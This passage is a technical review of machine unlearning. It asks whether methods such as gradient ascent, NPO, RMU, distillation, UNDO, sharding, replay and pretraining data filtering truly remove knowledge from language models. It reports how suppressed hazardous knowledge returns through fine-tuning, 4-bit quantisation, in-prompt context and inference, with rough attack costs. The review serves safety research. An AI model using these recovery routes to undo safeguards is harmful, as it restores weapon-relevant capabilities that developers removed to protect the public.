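| Recovered after training on the erased clause | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median number of passes this took | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Recovered after training on all clauses | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recovered after training on other clauses only | 46% | 83% | 0% |

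Gradient ascent and task vectors left the clause's pattern almost unchanged, although the network no longer responded to the clause. For example, if the four weights of the positive neuron described above fall from 1 to 0.75, their sum is 3, which the bias cancels, so the neuron is silent. The four weights are still equal, so their cosine distance from the original weights is exactly 0, and anyone who reads the weights can still see the clause.

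The distance of about 1 after distillation is harder to interpret. As with pruning masks, neuron order is arbitrary, so two networks that have both learned a clause can have a distance of about 1 if they started from different random weights. Kodama and colleagues do not mention matching the neurons before measuring the distance.

The distilled networks' failure to recover the clause is better evidence that distillation removed it, but not strong evidence. These networks also failed to learn the clause from data that included it along with the others. They evidently learned slowly under these training conditions, so training on the other clauses might have failed to bring the clause back even if some trace of it had survived.

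Erased clauses came back more often when they shared inputs with other clauses. In those cases, training on the other clauses restored the erased one in 83 percent of runs when it had been erased by gradient ascent, in all runs when it had been erased by task vectors, and in 6 percent when it had been erased by distillation. The 6 percent does not necessarily mean that any knowledge survived, because training on one clause can also teach a network something about an overlapping one.

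The recovery measure also has a weakness, because a network that had become more likely to answer yes to everything would pass the 80 percent mark. Kodama and colleagues measured false alarms but do not report them for the recovered networks. The distilled networks had the same training and did not pass, so this training does not make every network answer yes. A comparison with a network trained from scratch without the clause would still have been useful.

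### Does recovery retrace the erasure?

Kodama and colleagues consider two explanations for why training on other clauses brings back the erased one. The erasure may be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights undoes it. Or the training may move the weights back toward their values before the erasure, because the clauses share neurons.

To distinguish these, they compared two changes for each neuron and clause. One, d₀, leads from the erased weights back to the original ones. The other, d, leads from the erased weights to the weights after fine-tuning. The parallel fraction is the part of d that lies along the line of d₀, divided by the whole length of d:

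parallel fraction = |d · d₀| / (‖d‖ ‖d₀‖).

In the example, erasure lowered four weights from 1 to 0.75, so d₀ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Suppose fine-tuning then raises them to 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, so d = (0.15, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20). The length of d is 0.308, of which 0.300 lies along d₀, so the parallel fraction is 0.97. The weights have regained 60 percent of what they lost. Their sum is 3.6, which exceeds the bias, so the neuron detects the clause again.

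Random drift is a poor explanation for the changes to the erased clause's weights. The clauses in the experiment had between four and eight inputs, and a random change would have an average parallel fraction of about 0.42 for four weights and about 0.29 for eight. The averages for the erased clause were much higher, between 0.97 and 1.00 after unlearning with task vectors and between 0.85 and 1.00 after gradient ascent.

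However, the parallel fraction has no sign. It would also be 0.97 if fine-tuning had lowered the four weights by 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, moving them further from their original values.

Another, simpler reason to expect a value near 1 is that all the inputs of a clause play the same role. The examples used to erase the clause have all of its inputs on at once, so erasure changes their weights into a given neuron by about the same amount. In later training on other clauses, these inputs are on about equally often, and their weights again change by similar amounts. Both changes then lie along the same line, whether the later one reverses the erasure or continues it.

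Two results fit this simpler explanation. After task vectors, even the clauses that Kodama and colleagues did not try to erase scored 0.91 to 1.00. After gradient ascent, more than half of the networks trained on other clauses did not recover the erased one, yet its parallel fraction averaged 0.98 to 0.99. The recoveries show that the weights often moved far enough in a useful direction. A signed measure, reported separately for networks that did and did not recover the clause, would show whether the weights were retracing the erasure.

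### How rounding can undo unlearning

Small edits to a model's weights can also be lost without any further training. To save memory, developers often round a finished model's weights so that each takes up 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 or 32, a step called quantisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can bring back what a language model appeared to have forgotten. In the version they describe, a weight w becomes

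Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step Δ is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. With 4 bits, both values round to 0.3 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, they round to 0.31875 and 0.33125, so the edit survives.

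Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model trained on the Harry Potter books. They gave it the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real one, with 100 for a perfect match. In the two unlearned models shown here, a penalty kept the predictions on retain data close to the original model's:

| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
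| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding did not raise the score of the retrained model, so the text that the unlearned models recovered must have been in their weights. Rounding also repaired damage from gradient ascent. It raised the score on questions about retained material from 33.7 to 51.3 when the weights were rounded to 4 bits, about the same as the rounded original model's 50.5. This suggests that rounding reversed much of the edit as a whole.

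Across all the unlearning methods that protect retained knowledge, the average share of knowledge meant to be forgotten that was still present rose from 21 percent at full precision to 83 percent after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The 4-bit figures appear to use the rounded original model as the baseline, which makes them somewhat higher. Zhang and colleagues report 89 percent for gradient ascent (75.6 divided by 85.3), but it would be 76 percent compared with the unrounded original.

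The effect was milder in Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model that *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) tested on a set of facts. After unlearning with NPO, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the verbatim recall score from 20.6 to 36.8, compared with 58 for the original model.

### Is the edit too small, or the forgetting too fragile?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to small edits. To protect the rest of a model's knowledge, unlearning typically uses learning rates at least ten times lower than ordinary training, so most weights hardly move. In line with this, larger edits survived 4-bit rounding in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small set of added weights at a higher learning rate and merged them into the model before rounding.

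But an edit smaller than the rounding step doesn't always disappear. When weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.345 to 0.355 rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, an edit of 0.01 pushes about one in ten across a boundary, and each of these changes by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.01. Rounding makes the edit uneven and noisy but doesn't cancel it over many weights. The fact that most weights round to their old values is therefore not a complete explanation.

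Ranjan and colleagues tried to count the edits that survive rounding. When unlearning could change the whole model, 0.7 to 0.9 percent of the edited weights moved by at least half a rounding step, compared with 5.6 percent when the researchers confined the edits to selected layers. Half a step is too strict a threshold, because a much smaller edit can change the rounded value of a weight near a rounding boundary. The researchers report a median whole-model edit of about a sixth of a step, and an edit of that size has a 15 to 18 percent chance of changing the rounded value.

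The reported figures for the selected layers also seem inconsistent. The median edit there was 1.18 times half a step, so more than half of the edits should be above the threshold, but the reported share is 5.6 percent.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that the forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, so a small change to the weights can undo it, while retained knowledge tolerates the same change. When they moved an unlearned model's weights along two random directions, the loss on the forget set changed much more steeply than the loss on the retain set. If they are right, rounding restores the knowledge by adding noise, even if part of the edit survives.

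Wang and colleagues then simulated rounding during unlearning for the weights that most affected forgetting. With this change, the 4-bit score after gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books was 6.2 instead of 75.6. The result fits both explanations, because training with simulated rounding should also favour edits large enough to survive it. A better test would add random noise of the same size as the rounding errors to the weights, without rounding them. If the forgotten text came back, fragility would be the cause.

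Not all unlearning fails in this way. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method whose score on the books stayed at about 0.9 after 4-bit rounding. On news articles, the score rose from 1.1 to 5.8, well below the 20.1 of a retrained model after the same rounding.

### From small networks to language models

The small networks show that a method can suppress a concept while leaving its pattern in the weights almost intact. The recovery rates of 46 and 83 percent are specific to these formulas and training settings, and Kodama and colleagues leave larger models for future work. Most of the evidence that weights can be read in this way comes from networks with a single layer between input and output. Adler and colleagues found that such networks began to make errors once they had about as many clauses to learn as neurons.

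Several layers of a language model may contribute to its knowledge of one fact. Unlearning can therefore leave knowledge in layers it barely changes, such as the earlier layers in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, in addition to any pattern that survives in the weights it edits. The small networks have no earlier layers where a clause could survive.

Language models' activations recover in a way that partly resembles the small networks' recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared activations before unlearning, after it and after relearning. Unlearning changed them mainly along the directions in which they vary most, which many different inputs share. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of the change along these directions, and much less along the others. This measure shows whether the activations return towards their original values, which the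 parallel fraction does not.

Larger edits seem harder to reverse. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), a method that resisted relearning better than NPO also moved the weights much further, especially from the middle layers onwards. But general damage to the model also moves the weights a long way, so the size of an edit doesn't measure how much knowledge was removed.

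How the weights are edited may also matter. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared methods that adjust each weight separately with versions that treat a layer's weights as a whole matrix. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, the matrix versions reproduced less of the forgotten text, and with NPO the result stayed close to that of a model never trained on that text. The two groups used different optimisers, which may explain part of the difference.

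Knowledge erased with the method in *RepSelect* (2026) was harder to recover than knowledge erased from the small networks. The method's edits avoid the directions in which activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, they lowered the average probability of the right answer to questions about hazardous biology from 16.0 to 2.0 percent. The probability was 1.9 percent after 4-bit rounding and 2.0 percent after fine-tuning on unrelated text. Fine-tuning on data chosen to reteach the erased knowledge raised it only to 3.8 percent.

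NPO was a weak competitor in this test because, under the same limit on changes to ordinary text, it lowered the probability only to 13.7 percent. The results also lack a comparison with a model never trained on the hazardous material, so although a stable 2 percent shows that the suppression is hard to undo, the knowledge could still be in the weights.

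## Which methods remove knowledge, and at what cost?

Editing a trained model always leaves some doubt about whether the knowledge is gone, because the unchanged parts of the model may still hold it. Discarding more of the model reduces that doubt, but the developer then has to rebuild more of its abilities.

### Retraining and shards

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data discards the old weights, so nothing in the new model can come from the forget set. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* why it is hard to get the same result by subtracting a record's influence from a trained model. Each training step starts from the weights produced by all the earlier steps. If a record changes step 1,000, every later step is slightly different, and nobody has an efficient way to calculate what the final weights would have been without that record.

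Their sharding method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), keeps the guarantee that retraining gives and reduces the work:

1. Divide the data into S shards and train a separate model on each, without passing any updates between the models.
2. Divide each shard into slices, add them to the training data one at a time, and save the weights before each addition.
3. Answer every query by combining the answers of all the models.
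4. To delete a record, load the weights that its model had before the record's slice arrived, and continue training without the record.

With 20 shards, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining, and the slices reduce this further. The advantage shrinks when requests arrive together. If 50 requests fall at random across 20 shards, they affect an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18.5 shards, so nearly every model needs some retraining. A developer could use more shards, but this means more models to train and maintain (*SoK*, 2026).

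Each model also learns from less data and may be weaker as a result. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs other techniques, such as transfer learning, for complex ones. In transfer learning, each model starts from weights already trained on other data.

### Why a pretrained checkpoint is not enough

Retraining that starts from already trained weights can guarantee the removal only of data used after those weights were saved. Suppose a web page in a model's pretraining data gives Hanna Orbeck's birth city, and a developer later fine-tunes the model on a file that also contains it. Going back to the pretrained weights and repeating the fine-tuning without her data removes what the model learned about her from the file, but what it learned from the web page remains in the weights. Bird photographs in the pretraining data caused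 the same problem in Jang and colleagues' restoration test.

A checkpoint saved during training is a safe starting point only if training had not yet used any of the forget set. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built an exact deletion system on this principle. During training, the system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete examples, it loads the last checkpoint saved before any of them was used and replays the rest of the run, replacing them with dummy sequences of zero weight.

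X tested this on Pythia 2.8B, an existing language model, by continuing its training and then deleting a random 5 percent of the new examples. The replay matched a separate run that gave those examples no weight, bit for bit across all 2.78 billion parameters. This is far stronger evidence than any behavioural test, but it covers only the continued training, not the text Pythia had seen earlier.

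Replay can also take almost as much computation as training again. If each example appears once and n deleted examples are scattered at random, the first of them comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through the run. The system can therefore skip an average of half the run for one deleted example, but only 1 percent for 99. Replay doesn't work for a model whose developer did not keep the records.

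### Copying behaviour into new weights

Distillation discards the old weights but keeps the model's behaviour. A student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher network gives to each possible next token. In Kodama and colleagues' small networks, it was the only method that seemed to remove a clause. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the experiment that Zhou cited, tested it on language models with two tasks:

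| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the models | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to forget | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training of the original model | 1 billion tokens in each language | All four operations, mixed with English text |
| Training of the never-taught model | The English text only | Addition and subtraction, with more English text |

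They first trained two students to imitate the never-taught model, using text that included the material to be forgotten. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random ones. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the teacher gives to token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree completely, and it fell close to zero for both students. The student with the old weights therefore behaved almost exactly like a model that had never learned Korean, even when the text in front of it was Korean. An unlearning method that works only on outputs could hardly do better.

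Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the teacher on the forgotten material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. In the language task, the 500 steps used about 8 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the Korean text in the original training.

The student with the old weights regained the forgotten ability much faster than the other two models. The student that started from random weights took about as long as the teacher, which had never been taught the ability. This held in both tasks and at every learning rate tested.

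Since the students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, the difference must have come from their starting weights. The old weights might have helped only because they had already been trained for a long time, and no student started from weights trained equally long on something else. But the random-start student in the language task had trained on roughly twice as much text as its teacher and relearned no faster, so the amount of training probably mattered little.

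A developer who wants a model to unlearn something does not usually have a model that was never taught it to use as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that had been unlearned using gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which pushes the predictions on forget data towards equal probabilities for all tokens. They distilled each teacher into a network with random weights, using the original training data and as many steps as the original training. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as the never-taught model.

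Distillation passes on any ability that still shows in the teacher's outputs, so the result depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic task, the MaxEnt teacher had 80 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 percent on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher had 62 percent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, and its student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student.

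Distillation can also pass on signs of suppression. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4 nats, almost exactly the loss from giving equal probability to each of the model's roughly 256,000 tokens. A model that had never learned Korean would be unlikely to spread probability so evenly. A student that copies these predictions may be easy to distinguish from a model that was never taught Korean, even if it relearns the language just as slowly.

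### Damaging the old weights first

Distilling into random weights takes about as long as retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), which damages the old weights without discarding them completely. The student starts from

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets the amount of damage, from 0 to 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.35. At these settings, UNDO mostly shrinks the weights. Unlike EU-K, it changes the lower layers too.

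The student then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it reaches 95 percent of that model's performance on the retained material, or has gone through the training data once. More damage made models more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. In the language task, resistance grew roughly in proportion to α. In the arithmetic task, damage below α = 0.55 had little benefit.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues report that it used 60 to 80 percent as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. They measured computation in training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher. A teacher the same size as the student adds about a third to the computation by the usual estimate, so the true figure may be between 80 and 107 percent. The saving in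 labels is more certain, because distillation can use unlabelled text.

UNDO was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. The aim was to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. UNDO slowed the relearning of this material, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, fell from 55 to 49 percent. With α = 0.6, MMLU accuracy fell to 25 percent, the same as guessing. Overall, UNDO balanced resistance to relearning and general ability no better than methods that need less compute.

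Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma was originally trained on. In the small models, UNDO needed 20 to 35 percent of the original data to recover at α = 0.6. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't have the data or computation to test it on a model of Gemma's size.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can leave it out of the training data, so that the finished model is a never-taught model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents and a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. Running the classifier took less than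 1 percent of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. Neither version measurably harmed unrelated abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge, but models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, quickly recovered theirs.

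A filter can also remove parts of documents. An article about growing vegetables may contain one sentence about disease, and deleting the whole article wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent was about a 30th. Token filtering slightly reduced accuracy on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

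A fine-tuning test measured how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards, which the factor of 7,000 does not. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Document filtering therefore looks much less effective here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differed in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

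Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during training. Their models learned from text without medical documents, but after every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents that the filter had removed. These are the results for models with about 1 billion weights. The losses are differences from an unfiltered model, and the last column gives the amount of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered one:

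| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology answers | Loss on medical answers | Medical tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

With DETER, a model needed 20 times as many tokens to learn medicine as with document filtering alone, and its performance on biology suffered less than with token filtering or RMU. A model this slow to learn medicine differs from one that never saw the removed documents, so the suppression has left its own trace. That would count against DETER as a way of deleting data, but it is useful for keeping knowledge out of a model. The resistance is limited, however, since two million tokens are only about 0.01 percent of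 the pretraining text, and by the end of the longest attack the model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

### How filtered knowledge can be added back

Filtering can be reversed with little computation. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. The models became worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially the larger models, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing time.

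Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run against the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be the bigger obstacle. They fine-tuned on documents collected for WMDP, a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. Text that is actually dangerous may be even harder to collect. But the difficulty of collecting data offers no protection where the data removed from training are public, as viral protein sequences often are.

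A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a research abstract that contained the answer, their filtered models did well on hazardous questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn without knowing any particular fact.

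### Facts that the model can infer

A deleted fact can return without fine-tuning or help from the prompt if the model can infer it from facts that remain. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give an example from the Harry Potter books. Suppose a model has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It still has two other facts:

1. Arthur Weasley is Ron's father.
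2. Arthur Weasley is Ginny's father.

It follows that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Deleting either fact breaks this chain, but another runs through their mother, Molly.

Wang and colleagues developed DUMIC, a method that searches a model for such chains and uses a second language model to check which ones support the deleted fact. It then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and finds the set with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every chain, known as a minimum cut.

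Suppose the confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. The two facts about Ginny's parents have a total confidence of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, lower than any other pair whose deletion breaks both chains, so they are the ones to delete. An ordinary unlearning method then targets these two facts and the original one.

They tested DUMIC on 100 Harry Potter facts in each of two language models. With NPO as the unlearning method, the results were:

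| Model | Facts unlearned | Chains weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
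| Gemma4-31B | Target and minimum cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

A chain score of 1 means that every chain is broken. Unlearning every supporting fact achieved this on Gemma only by ruining the model. The minimum cut did much less damage but left more chains usable. It also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, its chain score averaged over five unlearning methods was 0.99 with 50 targets and 0.73 with 200.

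The score comes from multiple-choice questions about the individual supporting facts. It does not measure whether the model can still infer the target, or whether fine-tuning would restore those facts.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it keeps of the old model | Evidence of removal | Damage to other abilities | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Nothing | By construction | Only what the deleted data had taught | A full training run |
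| Shards | Sub-models that never saw the data | By construction | Weaker sub-models on complex tasks | About 1/S of a run for one request |
| Replay | A checkpoint from before the data | By construction | Only what the deleted data had taught | From half a run for one example to nearly all of it for many |
| Distillation into random weights | Its outputs | Relearning about as slow as in a never-taught model, at best | Inherited from the unlearned teacher | About a full run |
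| UNDO | Shrunken weights with some noise | The same at its strongest setting | Small in small models, 6 points on MMLU in Gemma | 60 to 80 percent of the steps of a run |
| Fine-tuning methods such as NPO and RMU | Nearly everything | Often contradicted by relearning | From slight to severe | Often a few hundred steps or fewer |
| Filtering before training | No old model exists | By construction, for text the filter catches | Some loss in neighbouring subjects | Less than 1 percent extra in *Deep Ignorance* |

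For a model that already exists, none of these methods combines strong evidence of removal with a low cost. The cheaper reliable options all require a developer to prepare before training, by dividing the data into shards, setting up a record of the run or filtering the text. Shilov and colleagues' method also required preparation, since they reserved part of the network for biology so that they could delete it later. A developer who receives an unexpected removal request after training has to choose between an expensive rebuild and an edit that may only suppress the knowledge.

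### Which standard for which request?

A privacy request concerns particular records, so the right standard is a model that was never trained on them. Retraining, shards and replay can meet this standard. Differential privacy, which limits how far any one record can change the weights, cannot guarantee complete removal. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the limit is always above zero, because a model that no record could influence would learn nothing.

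The person who requested the deletion also needs proof of it. The weights alone cannot provide that proof, because training on different data can produce the same weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore rely on showing that the training algorithm never used the record. X explicitly leaves open whether a technical guarantee satisfies the law.

Resistance to relearning is less important for privacy, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model on the sentence about Hanna Orbeck's birth city already has the sentence. Two other risks matter much more. The fact may return after training on other people's data, and an unnaturally low probability for "Lisbon" may reveal that she asked for deletion. Extra suppression in the style of DETER could make her request easier to detect.

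Unlearning is harder to judge when a model can infer the deleted fact from other facts. A model retrained without the sentence that Ron and Ginny are siblings could still infer this from who their parents are, so by the never-taught standard the inference is not a failure. Preventing it would require deleting facts that nobody asked to delete, some of them about other people. But a person whose illness a model can still infer from other records may reasonably feel that the deletion achieved little.

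A model with public weights doesn't have to be equivalent to one that was never taught a dangerous capability, and such equivalence isn't enough to prevent misuse. A filtered model may meet that standard, yet an attacker who has the data may still be able to teach it the capability for less than 100 dollars. The developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies or recall them once a better attack appears. The relevant measure is therefore how much data, skill and computation the easiest known attack requires, including attacks that supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or lead the model to infer it. A safeguard is worth having if that effort exceeds what an attacker would need to get the same help without the model.
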